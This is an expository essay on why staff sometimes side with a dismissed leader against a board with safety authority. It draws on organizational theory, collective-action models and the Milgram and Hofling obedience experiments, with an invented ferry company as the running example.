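# When informal loyalty overrides formal authority in safety-critical organizations

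## Formal authority, informal loyalty and what counts as a confrontation

Most organizations have a body above the leader, such as a company's board of directors, a charity's trustees or the ministry an army answers to. Law or a charter usually gives that body an undisputed right to dismiss the leader. Sometimes the body dismisses the leader but cannot enforce the decision because the staff will not carry on without them. This happened at the AI company OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to his return within days.

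Formal authority is the right to make decisions that a person or body holds by law, charter or rank, whether or not anyone complies. Safety authority is the formal authority to halt an activity, overrule a decision or dismiss someone to prevent serious harm. A board that can stop a product launch has it, and so does a ministry that can relieve a reckless general. Informal loyalty is a willingness to follow a particular person for reasons other than their office, and it can continue after they leave that office.

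Economists draw a related line. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority from real authority, by which they mean effective control over decisions. Shareholders, they observe, have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate those directors, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Their explanation is information. In their model a principal (say, a board) and an agent (say, the management) choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent suggests, which brings her on average only a fraction α of B. Her expected payoff is

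E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out. A board with too much on its agenda has a low E, and its managers then run the firm although the board has kept every legal right.

This explains much everyday drift, but not a failed dismissal. Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal can always reverse a subordinate's decision. They leave out the agent's option to quit because, in their basic set-up, the principal's choice never leaves the agent worse off than having no project at all. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the principal's choice may impose a substantial loss on the agent. A contested dismissal is such a case. The board has decided, and the expression above has no term for staff who hear the decision and refuse it.

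### Obeying an office and obeying a person

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) treated rule over other people as the probability that a given group will obey a given command. People obey out of habit, affection, material advantage or ideals, but Weber thought that even together these were too weak a foundation for a lasting system of rule. Such a system normally also needs people to believe that it is legitimate, and he distinguished three grounds for that belief.

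Under legal authority, people accept a set of rules and the right of those who hold office under them to give orders. They owe obedience to the impersonal rules, and to an official only within the scope of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief established by long custom, out of personal loyalty and within customary limits. Under charismatic authority, they follow an individual out of devotion to that person's exceptional qualities, such as heroism or an exemplary character.

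Weber warned that real cases are seldom pure. A chief executive who founded the company, for example, has the legal authority of his post and often a personal following as well. The board has only legal authority over the staff, so dismissing him removes his post but not his following. In Weber's pure charismatic group, no one is appointed or dismissed. The leader calls those he chooses, so a board resolution has little influence over anyone who follows him for his charisma.

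People made the same separation long before companies existed. *Loyalty*, John Kleinig's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts how loyal subjects of corrupt kings, anxious to avoid a charge of treason, distinguished their loyalty to kingship from their loyalty to the king on the throne. Unlike those subjects, staff who defy a board put loyalty to a person above loyalty to the office.

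Personal authority depends on recognition by the followers, and Weber expected it to fade if the leader failed for long, above all if his leadership stopped benefiting them. If he is right, a board is least likely to prevail against a leader whose venture is thriving. This is a particular problem for bodies responsible for safety, because preventing a harm means acting while things still look fine.

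### Orders that people do not weigh

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, examined authority from the perspective of those who receive orders. *Chester Barnard revisited* (Walsh and Brady, 2019) traces his thinking from that book to his late letters. Barnard held that the decision whether an order has authority "lies with the person to whom it is addressed". He meant this as a description of working life, and wrote that disobedience is surprisingly common even in the best organizations.

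He therefore had to explain why organizations work at all. His answer was partly the informal organization, which secures people's assent outside the chain of command, and partly the "zone of indifference", the range of orders people follow without questioning them.

In an invented example, a ferry company's board tells the crews to file their weekly reports on Tuesday instead of Monday. They comply without asking whether the board has good reasons. A month later the board dismisses the managing director, who has run the line for twenty years, because she refuses to take an ageing ship out of service. It tells the crews to report to a stranger. The two orders have the same legal standing, but the dismissal falls outside the zone, and every captain thinks about it, talks to the other captains, and decides what to do.

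Barnard also noticed that an order which seems to contradict the organization's main purpose usually needs an explanation, because without one the staff are likely to carry it out badly or not at all. Safety orders often seem contradictory in this way to the people who receive them, as when the board wants to stop a ferry and the crews have spent their careers keeping ferries on schedule.

The acceptance theory does not predict what will happen in such a case. If an order has authority only when people accept it, then saying that it failed for lack of authority merely repeats that people did not accept it. Walsh and Brady judge that Barnard had no fully coherent theory in 1938. He could explain why authority works and why it often fails, but he could not fit commitment and a sense of responsibility into an idea as negative as indifference. Barnard came to a similar view, and in interviews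 in 1961 he called the emphasis on authority the great weakness of his book and said that responsibility comes first.

*Barnard's Regret*, an article on this change of mind, suggests explaining members' compliance with an institution's needs by ethical acceptance rather than self-interested indifference. The difference matters for safety orders because indifferent crews will follow the board only until doing so goes against their own interests. Crews who feel responsible for their passengers may follow it even then, but they may also defy it if they believe its order is dangerous.

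The words "formal" and "informal" need some care for the same reason. *Incorporating the contrary*, a critique of Barnard's method, argues that he built his pairs of opposites to legitimize the dominance of formal organization. Having formal authority, as defined above, does not mean that a board is right, and staff who side with a leader against a board are sometimes correcting a bad decision.

### Four motives behind one signature

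Suppose the ferry crews sign a petition for the director's return. Kleinig's working definition of loyalty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may be costly. Some of the signatures may express that. Others need not:

- One captain is loyal to the director herself. He would sign if it cost him his job, and he would follow her to another line for less pay.
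- A manager holds shares that will be worth far more if the director completes a planned sale of the company. This is self-interest, and the board could win him over by guaranteeing the money.
- An engineer has inspected the old ship and thinks it safe. She agrees with the director's policy. She would work just as happily for a successor who kept it, and would drop the director if the director changed her mind.
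- A purser has no view on the ship or the director but believes that the company will collapse if the others walk out. He would withdraw his name if he were confident that they would stay. He is in what theorists call a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others are expected to do.

Weber allowed for most of this. He wrote that whole groups may feign loyalty out of opportunism or practise it for material gain, and that people may submit because they see no acceptable alternative. He also distinguished obeying a command from agreeing with it. He set these differences aside because they did not affect his classification of claims to legitimacy, but anyone trying to predict how a confrontation will end has to consider them. A board will not win people over if it addresses the wrong motive, for example by offering the loyal captain a pay guarantee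 or showing the purser a surveyor's report on the hull.

The legal theorist George Fletcher tests loyalty by asking whether a person would refuse to follow a competitor who beckons. Kleinig replies that loyalty often involves no competitor, and that one can also ask what a person would give up for it. Fletcher's test gives an odd result when staff threaten to follow their leader to a rival firm, because they count as loyal to the leader but disloyal to the company. Kleinig's question is more useful for interpreting a petition. The first person to sign takes a risk that someone signing after nine-tenths of their colleagues does not. If a rival has already offered every signatory a job, signing carries almost no risk and is weak evidence of loyalty to anyone.

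Siding with the leader is therefore behavior that an observer can count. Informal loyalty is one of four possible causes, and an observer cannot distinguish it from the other three using only a list of who sided with the leader.

### What counts as a confrontation, and who won

A confrontation is an open episode in which a governing body and a leader or workforce make incompatible demands and staff must choose between them. The ferry dismissal becomes a confrontation when the crews learn that the board wants the ship in port and the director wants it at sea, and each captain has to decide whose instructions to follow.

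Whistleblowing does not fit this description. An engineer who sends hull inspection records to the maritime regulator is reporting a danger to someone with the power to act on it. Her colleagues do not have to choose between two commands, and they may never learn that she reported it. She is also relying on the regulator's formal authority against her own management.

Barnard was describing quiet non-compliance when he wrote about how commonly people disobey. The captains agree that the old ship must be retired but keep finding reasons to run it for one more season. The board's order remains in place on paper, nobody has asked the board to withdraw it, and the board may not know that anything is wrong. This may well be the more common way for safety authority to fail, and it is much harder to study. Either kind of episode can turn into a confrontation once somebody makes the disagreement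 public and asks others to take sides.

Open disagreement alone does not count as a confrontation. Kleinig says a loyal opposition stays within limits compatible with the well-being of what it opposes and generally stops short of anything like rebellion. A letter asking the board to reconsider is well within those limits, but a threat of mass resignation that could ruin the company probably is not, though people who make such threats tend to believe they are saving the company.

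Authority survives a confrontation if the decision stands and the body that made it keeps the power to make the next one. A confrontation can have three outcomes. The decision holds if the director stays dismissed, the ship stays in port, and the same board meets the following month with its powers intact. It holds with concessions if the dismissal stands but the board has to give something in return, such as an outside inquiry, a successor the crews trust, or its chair's resignation. It is reversed if the director comes back or the board otherwise gives up its decision.

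It can be difficult to tell a concession from a reversal. One resignation from the board is a concession. If so many members resign that the director's allies can choose the next board, the existing board has lost the power to make the next decision, and the case counts as a reversal even if the director never gets her job back. The classification also depends on when it is made, since a dismissal that survives the first week can be overturned in the second month. A decision classified as "held" may still have been a mistake.

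### Why famous cases give no base rate

Journalists and historians write about dismissals that collapse. When a board removes a leader on safety grounds and everyone turns up for work the next day, there is little to report, and the public often never hears why the leader left.

Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose boards make 1,000 such dismissals and staff force the reversal of 20, a true rate of 2 percent. Suppose writers record every one of the reversals and 2 percent of the 980 dismissals that held, which is about 20. A researcher who collects all the recorded cases will have about 40, half of them reversals. In general, if r is the true rate of reversal, p the chance that a reversal enters the record and q the chance that an uneventful dismissal does, the share of reversals in the collection is

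r·p / (r·p + (1 − r)·q)

and nobody knows p or q well enough to work back to r.

A collection of famous cases can still show how a reversal unfolds and which steps recur. But if writers choose cases because the staff revolted together, mass revolt will look like a standard part of every contested dismissal.

A complete list of attempts in a field, successful or not, would remove much of this bias but would still miss the confrontations that never took place. A board may not hold the vote if it expects its staff to walk out, and a leader who expects the staff to stay may resign quietly before the board acts. Both very weak and very strong safety authority can therefore go unrecorded, and open fights come disproportionately from organizations where each side thought it could win.

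## Models of why staff side with a leader or a governing body

Economists and sociologists have built several models that apply to a choice like the ferry captains', although nobody designed them for contested dismissals. The simplest model treats signing the petition as a bet on who will win.

### The captain's bet

A captain must decide whether to sign before she knows the result. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the director wins, G what she gains by having signed if the director wins, and L what she loses by having signed if the board wins. Not signing counts as zero. She signs if

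p·G > (1 − p)·L

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose G is 1 and L is 4, because the board would dismiss her and she knows no other trade. The bar is then 4/5, so she signs only if she thinks the director has a better than 80 percent chance. If a rival line offers her a job, L falls to 0.5, for the trouble of moving, and the bar falls to 0.5/1.5, or one third. She will then sign even if she thinks the director will probably lose, although her opinion of the director has not changed. The rival's offer is an outside option, something a person can fall back on if she leaves or loses her job. A board that promises not to punish signatories also lowers L, which makes signing easier.

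G covers only what the captain gains from signing itself, such as the director's gratitude, her colleagues' respect or the satisfaction of having taken a stand. It excludes the pleasure of having the director back, which she would enjoy whether or not she signed. If signing brings her nothing, any risk will stop her, however much she wants the director back. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a book on public ceremonies and game theory, separates this free-rider problem, in which everyone prefers to leave the effort to others, from a coordination problem like the purser's, whose choice depended on what he expected his colleagues to do.

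When G is large enough, the captain's bet is a coordination problem, because p depends on how many others sign. Suppose p is 0.1 if nobody else signs and rises evenly to 0.9 if everybody does. A captain with a bar of 0.8 then signs if she expects more than 87.5 percent of her colleagues to sign. With the rival's offer, 30 percent is enough. If every captain has the 0.8 bar, a unanimous petition and an empty one are both stable, because each captain has correctly predicted what the others will do and has no reason to change her decision. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book was reviewed in Good Authority, analyses military coups as games of this kind.

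People sometimes become less likely to act when they expect more others to do so. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the annual 1 July march against authoritarian rule. They asked the students whether they planned to march and how many classmates they expected to join. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates were planning to go. Among those told, students who had guessed too low raised their expectations and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high became more likely to.

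The researchers suggest that some students who expected a big crowd left the marching to others, that a bigger crowd may bring a harsher crackdown, and that marching in a small crowd signals conviction more strongly. They expect coordination to dominate in one-off showdowns that end with a ruler ousted or a movement crushed. A contested dismissal looks more like such a showdown than like a yearly march, but this is only an argument by analogy. News that a petition is growing might also persuade some staff that it can succeed without their signatures.

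### How one person can change the outcome

Captains differ in what they stand to lose, so they also differ in how many others must sign before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this a person's threshold, the number or proportion of others she must see join before she does. For example, he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

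Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

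The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, was just under about 12.2, around six people in 100 joined. Just above that value, nearly everyone did.

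Therefore, if a board surveys its staff and finds that captains are, on average, lukewarm about the director, it still knows little about how many will sign a petition against the director's dismissal. Even if nearly all of them sign, most may not have opposed the dismissal at the start.

Some people also influence others more than their numbers suggest. Granovetter considers someone with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 have joined and 52 have not. If she weighs everyone equally, she stays out. But if 20 of them are her friends, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. A department head's signature may count for more than a stranger's in the same way. The senior layer, meaning the executives, officers or department heads between the governing body and the rest of the staff, is therefore especially important.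 They often hear of a dismissal first, so they can supply the early signatures a petition needs or stop it by withholding them.

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier estimated what determined thresholds in 18 villages and used this to predict the other five. The threshold method beat standard statistics only when he could explain more than about half the variation in thresholds, and some of the variables he relied on could not have been known in advance. A board is unlikely to know enough about its staff to estimate their thresholds that well before it votes.

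### Private discontent and public lists

Staff who are unhappy with a board's decision often cannot see how many colleagues feel the same way, whereas the rioters in Granovetter's model can see how many people have joined. Each may complain only in private and assume that the others accept the decision, a condition sociologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Chwe argues that the missing element is common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In his example, two co-workers stand far apart on a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the invitation and still stay on the bus, because neither is sure that the other heard. If they catch each other's eye as the acquaintance calls out, each knows that the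 other knows, and they get off.

Governments have exploited the difference. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the long-fixed price of bread in Egypt in 1977, major riots followed. Chwe recounts that the government later shrank the loaves gradually and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Customers could notice the change in their own loaves but could not tell how many others had noticed.

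Imagine that 90 of 100 captains want the director back. If a consultant tells only the board, the captains learn nothing about each other's views. If the organizers post a list of signatories in the canteen, every captain sees who has signed and knows the others can see it too. Her estimate of p rises, and she knows that theirs does too. The list also shows who has not signed, which may reduce free-riding, since a captain whose name is missing may have to explain herself to colleagues.

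Signing a list is also better evidence that someone will act than complaining privately to a colleague. In a model of revolts, Jackson (2016) finds that protests and other acts that require effort or risk can reveal how many people are willing to participate when easier forms of communication may not. However, more information does not always help the rebels in this model. People may coordinate on a revolt when they know very little or a great deal about one another, but knowing the views of just a few others can make staying home the only equilibrium.

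Who talks to whom matters as well. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give an example from Chwe with four people, each willing to revolt if at least three of them do. People know the thresholds only of those they are linked to. In one version the links form a square, so each person knows two neighbours but not the person opposite. Person 1 knows that she and both her neighbours are willing, but the person opposite might not be. In that case her neighbours would not dare to act, because they do not know about each other. Everyone reasons this way, so nobody revolts. The other version, called the kite, has the same thresholds and the same number of links, but three of the four people all know one another and the fourth is linked to only one of them. In this version, the three who know one another revolt.

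Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* qualifies Granovetter's result. Chwe argues that bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is, because their extreme sensitivity to one person's threshold depends heavily on assuming that communication never runs both ways. Tightly knit groups create the common knowledge they need to act together. Three captains who have breakfast together can all agree to sign at once, so the board may gain little by talking one of them out of signing.

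In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) finds that networks with only the links needed for coordination sort people into initial adopters, followers and late adopters. People at each stage need to know about the earlier stages and have common knowledge among themselves. A management team that meets every morning is well placed to be the initial adopters.

Boards can use publicity too. In Chwe's view, submitting to an authority is a coordination problem, because each person is more willing to support it the more others do. A board that announces a dismissal to the whole staff at once, with the department heads and the successor in the room, gives everyone a reason to expect the others to comply. If it tells people one at a time, each has to guess whether the others will.

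### What the board knew before the fight

The betting model takes the two sides as given. Aghion and Tirole help to explain why a board may already be in a weak position when it acts. With E and e again standing for the chances that the board and the manager are informed, the manager in effect decides whenever he is informed and the board is not, which has a probability of

(1 − E)·e.

Suppose the probability that the board knows enough to decide is E = 0.3, and the probability that the other side does is e = 0.8. The board then makes 30 percent of decisions in practice, and the other side makes 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. In the remaining 14 percent, neither side knows enough and nothing happens.

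A board could try to correct this by investigating more. Raising E to 0.6 would cut the manager's share to 32 percent if e stayed the same. But a manager who expects the board to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so e falls. The harder the manager works and the closer his interests are to the board's, the less reason the board has to investigate. The board of an able and trusted manager may therefore know little about his work.

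The board is more likely to approve a manager's proposal with little or no checking when the decision is urgent. Dividing ownership among several principals often has the same effect, because each leaves the checking to the others. A manager whose interests differ enough from the board's also benefits from withholding information that would make its inquiries easier. Safety bodies are especially vulnerable to this because they most need information when a manager would rather proceed.

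Staff who have watched the leader settle most questions and the board approve the decisions have had little chance before a confrontation to see the board exercise good judgment. Because the board has relied on the leader for most of what it knows, it may also struggle to give reasons that the staff recognize. One remedy in the model is for a superior who deals with many subordinates over time to build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. Staff whose board has this reputation have some reason to take a rare intervention seriously even before they hear the explanation.

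### Leaving, speaking up and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman divides active responses to a disappointing organization into two kinds: to exit and take one's business elsewhere, or to stay and "voice one's complaints". His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up, and that the possibility of leaving gives their complaints force.

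A petition that threatens mass resignation combines voice and exit. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly step that an organization's leaders can prevent by changing policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of what the organization saves by keeping them. Suppose a walkout would cost the ferry company 10 million and the smallest concession that would keep the crews costs 4 million. Making that concession would save the company 6 million. Crews with no voice get only that concession, while crews who can bargain also get some of the 6 million.

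The rival's job offer therefore helps the director by lowering L for the captain who receives it and by making the threat of a walkout believable, which raises p for everyone. A captain with no offer may sign because her colleagues have offers. If nobody can afford to walk out, the threat neither lowers L nor raises p, and a board that knows this can wait.

Hirschman describes loyalty to an organization, not to a person, and a captain's loyalties to the two can conflict. A captain who cares about the ferry line may stay and work under the successor, or she may sign to save the line from a board she thinks is wrecking it. Her choice depends on whom she blames for the danger to the company, which Hirschman's categories do not predict.

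### Leaders whom nobody thinks they can replace

A board can also give way before any staff have signed. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) argues that some chief executives have power over boards because investors and directors believe that only this person can produce exceptional returns. The belief has this effect even if it is mistaken. *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) attributes such executives' authority more to charisma than to the size of their shareholdings. A Delaware court quoted Hamdani and Kastiel in January 2024 when it treated Elon Musk as a controlling shareholder of Tesla for the purposes of his pay award (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

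Hamdani and Kastiel doubt that the usual remedy for a weak board, appointing directors with no ties to the chief executive, works here. They argue that an independent director who wants the best for shareholders will also hesitate to lose someone she thinks is irreplaceable. Sophisticated investors behave similarly. Investors in the office-rental company WeWork let it do business with its own chief executive, and Netflix long ignored its shareholders' calls for governance changes.

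Such power fades when investors lose faith in the executive. Hamdani and Kastiel note that Musk's reputation suffered after he bought Twitter and Tesla's share price fell. Owners will also tolerate an executive only while the harm he does to the company (H) is less than the extra value they think he brings compared with a replacement (V).

H includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company has to pay for it. Suppose the ferry director adds 10 million in value, and running the old ship costs the company an expected 3 million in fines and claims and its passengers an expected 50 million in uncompensated injury. Investors who look only at the company keep her, because 10 million is more than 3 million. A board with a duty to protect passengers counts the full 53 million and dismisses her. It then faces investors, and perhaps staff, who still count only the company's 3 million.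 Hamdani and Kastiel reach a similar conclusion about misconduct in general. They expect shareholders to tolerate it, despite its effects on third parties, as long as the company's value does not suffer much.

The belief also affects the captains' bet. If they think the board cannot run the line without the director, they expect it to give in, so p is high before anyone signs. If the crews and lenders already trust a successor, p is lower from the start.

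### Attachment and duty

These models treat taking sides as a bet, which can seem to miss the point. A captain who loves the director will sign whatever the odds, and one who thinks the old ship will drown people will refuse even if every colleague signs. Barnard later had a similar regret about his own theory.

A modeller can answer by adding a term. Let a be the value the captain places on standing by the director whatever happens, negative if she feels a duty to stand by the board. She signs if

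p > (L − a) / (G + L).

When G = 1 and L = 4, an attachment of 1 lowers the bar from 0.8 to 0.6. An attachment of 4 lowers it to zero, so she signs if the director has any chance. A duty to the board of size 1 (a = −1) raises the bar to 1, so she never signs.

Granovetter similarly notes that someone in poor health, wearing a suit that must not get wet, has a lower threshold for opening his umbrella in a shower and so opens it sooner than others. He also warns against inferring people's convictions from their behaviour, citing interviews in which most delinquent boys did not think it right to commit crimes, or even particularly want to, but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Some people may sign a petition for a similar reason.

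But if a can take any value, the formula can fit any outcome and therefore explains none. Anyone who uses it has to estimate attachment from something other than the signature, such as whether staff backed the leader earlier when doing so was against their own interests and nobody was watching. Under Granovetter's test of the wider approach, a threshold model is in effect false when most people have thresholds of 0 or 100 percent, because other people's choices then don't affect theirs. If loyalty and duty alone determined who signed, roughly the same people would sign whether the list was secret or public.

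The objection is partly right, because attachment can change during the fight, and these models take people's preferences as given. A board may persuade some of the crews that they owe it their support by showing them the surveyor's report, or turn indifferent captains against it by dismissing the director without a hearing. The formula can record such a shift but cannot predict its size, so the case for giving reasons and fair procedure as predictors depends more on evidence than the case for the other predictors does.

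### The six predictors

Outside enforcement is the remaining influence on p. If a court or regulator will uphold the dismissal however many captains sign, p may stay at 0.1, and even the captain with a rival's offer and a bar of one third will not sign. Force can also backfire. Granovetter observes that when police arrive, people have more to lose by rioting, but those of a certain ideology may also have more to gain.

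The models together yield six claims about when a governing body's authority survives a confrontation, and each could turn out to be false.

- Authority survives less often when staff have good outside options, because defeat costs them less and their threat to leave is believable. If staff with firm job offers defied boards no more often than staff without them, this would be wrong.
- When staff can see one another's choices, private opposition turns into joint action more often. The claim fails if secret and public counts of support for a leader come out about the same.
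- The senior layer's position predicts what the rest of the staff do, because its members move early and others give their choices extra weight. Frequent cases of junior staff defeating a board that had its senior managers' united support would count against this.
- A board that gives its reasons and follows a fair procedure keeps more staff than one that does not, even when they dislike the decision. The evidence would refute this if explanations and hearings made no difference to compliance once the stakes were equal.
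- Authority survives more often when a court, regulator or other outside body will enforce the decision regardless of how many staff object. Boards with such backing should lose no more rarely than boards without it if the claim is false.
- The harder people believe the leader is to replace, the more likely the board is to back down. A record of boards holding firm just as often against supposedly irreplaceable leaders as against ordinary ones would refute this.

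## Experiments on obedience, conflicting orders and joint resistance

In a laboratory, a researcher can change one influence on obedience, such as whether colleagues refuse first, and keep the others constant. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. In the procedure that Milgram (1963) describes, an experimenter orders a volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, supposedly to study how punishment affects memory. The shock generator, which has 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts, is fake, and the learner is working for the experimenter.

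Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results of each against his handwritten data sheets and analysed 21 of them together. In the baseline version, the learner cries out from the next room and one experimenter tells the teacher to go on. The table gives the counts from *Meta-Milgram* for the baseline and for the versions most relevant to a confrontation.

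| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 4 of 20 |
| One of two experimenters takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers press him to obey | 29 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

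### When two authorities disagree

In the version with contradictory orders, two experimenters in identical coats sat at the same desk and took turns reading the instructions. They seemed to agree until 150 volts, when the learner made his first vehement protest. One then told the teacher to stop and the other told him to continue. Of the 20 teachers, 18 stopped at once, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. Some tried hard to find out which experimenter was senior.

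Milgram concluded that contradictory orders from authorities of equal rank paralyse action. But archival records show that the condition had a second part, in which four of the 20 teachers continued to 450 volts, still far below the baseline rate. Stopping also spared the teachers an unpleasant task, so the experimenter who said "stop" may have given them permission to do what they already wanted. Staff who believe in their leader's project usually want to carry on, so a board that tells them to stop lacks this advantage. Inaction can also favour one side. If a ferry company's board dismisses the director and she keeps issuing sailing orders, a captain who waits in port has in effect obeyed the board.

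In another version, two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would replace a learner who had supposedly cancelled. The loser sat in the electric chair and demanded at 150 volts to be let out, while his colleague at the desk insisted that the teacher continue. Thirteen of 20 teachers continued to the final shock, about the same proportion as with an ordinary learner. But when the only experimenter was in the chair and an ordinary man gave the orders, every teacher stopped at the experimenter's first protest.

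Milgram proposed that people look for a clear ranking and obey whoever is on top, even by a small margin. He suggested that a king in a dungeon cannot command as he did from the throne. A board that meets four times a year might be similarly weak against a chief executive whom the staff see every day. The evidence for this explanation is thin. A count of 13 out of 20 people is compatible with a true rate between about 41 and 85 percent. Teachers may also have reasoned that an experimenter would not sit in the chair himself if the shocks were dangerous.

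The experimenter's distance from the participant had a clearer effect. When the experimenter left the room, only nine of 40 participants obeyed fully, and distance still had an effect after Haslam and colleagues accounted for the other differences between versions of the experiment.

### Colleagues who refuse first

In the version with rebellious peers, three people shared the teacher's job, and two of them were working for Milgram. One refused to continue after 150 volts and moved to another part of the room, and the other did the same after 210 volts. The experimenter then ordered the real participant to carry on alone, and only four of 40 gave the highest shock.

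Several mechanisms could produce this drop. The participant learns that refusing is possible, that others also think the shocks are wrong, and that the experimenter does nothing to people who refuse. He also becomes solely responsible for the shocks, with two disapproving colleagues watching. In terms of the threshold models, some participants were willing to refuse once one or two others had. Because all these things changed at once, a board cannot use the result to decide whether to answer the first resignations with reasons or with penalties.

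When peers pressed the participant to obey, obedience rose only from 25 to 29 of 40 participants, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the combined analysis. Visible refusal therefore weakened the experimenter's authority much more than visible support strengthened it, although the baseline rate was already high and left less room for a rise. If organizations work the same way, a board loses more when a department head walks out over its decision than it gains when one endorses it.

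Most participants who refused to obey denied that the two rebels had been decisive. Interviews after a confrontation therefore call for caution, because staff may sincerely say that they made up their own minds even if colleagues swayed them.

### Obedience or commitment to a cause

Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) argue in *Working Toward the Experimenter* that participants in Milgram's experiments continued when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals more than with the learner. They call this "engaged followership" and offer it as an alternative to the common explanation that people hand responsibility to whoever is in charge. They asked psychologists and students to judge how far each of 15 versions of the experiment would encourage people to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions that these raters expected to encourage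 identification with the experimenter.

If people hand over responsibility to the person on top, a safety board can prevail over a leader by making its higher rank clear. But if they work for a cause, the board has to persuade them that its decision serves the cause better than the leader's does.

The ratings are indirect evidence, since they came from outsiders rather than the people giving the shocks. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined interviews that Milgram's team held with participants afterwards and found that many had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Relatively few cited a commitment to the experiment. Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, replied that this finding confirms and extends their account. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, maintained that more than one process was involved.

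Their position fits the evidence better. Trust that someone else has checked the danger is different from devotion to a cause, and people can have either without the other. An engineer who keeps working for a leader accused of recklessness may be devoted to the project, or may assume that the leader would never let it become dangerous. If the engineer is making that assumption, a board could change their mind by showing that nobody had checked.

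Newer work suggests that a relationship with the person at risk also weakens obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used a shorter, ten-switch version of Milgram's experiment in Poland. When participants only tested the learner, as is usual, 36 of 40 pressed every switch, up to 150 volts. The researchers expected fewer to do so if they had first taught the learner, and the results partly supported this. In a virtual-reality study, *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* (2020), participants who had experienced harassment from the victim's position complied less in a later Milgram scenario. The researchers think these participants identified more with the learner.

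Milgram ran a little-known version of his experiment in which the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. Only three of 20 teachers went to 450 volts. Here an attachment formed outside the laboratory did override formal authority, although the friend or relative was the person in danger and not a rival leader.

All of these comparisons depend on what participants believed. Haslam and colleagues note that many seem to have doubted the set-up, and that recordings show the experimenter often went beyond his script to get people to continue. One response is to remove the deception, as *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) does by using real shocks and telling participants they are real.

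### Nurses, doctors and an excessive dose

Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience on working hospital wards in 1966. A caller claiming to be a doctor the nurse did not know asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to act on such an order by phone. The drug was harmless. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

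For comparison, the team also gave the scenario to other nurses in writing. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 student nurses said they would not give the drug. A board that asks its staff in advance whether they would follow an improper instruction may get equally unreliable answers.

The best-known follow-up had the opposite result. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson had a caller order an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them consult one another as they normally would. Only two of 18 complied, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* points out that the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew.

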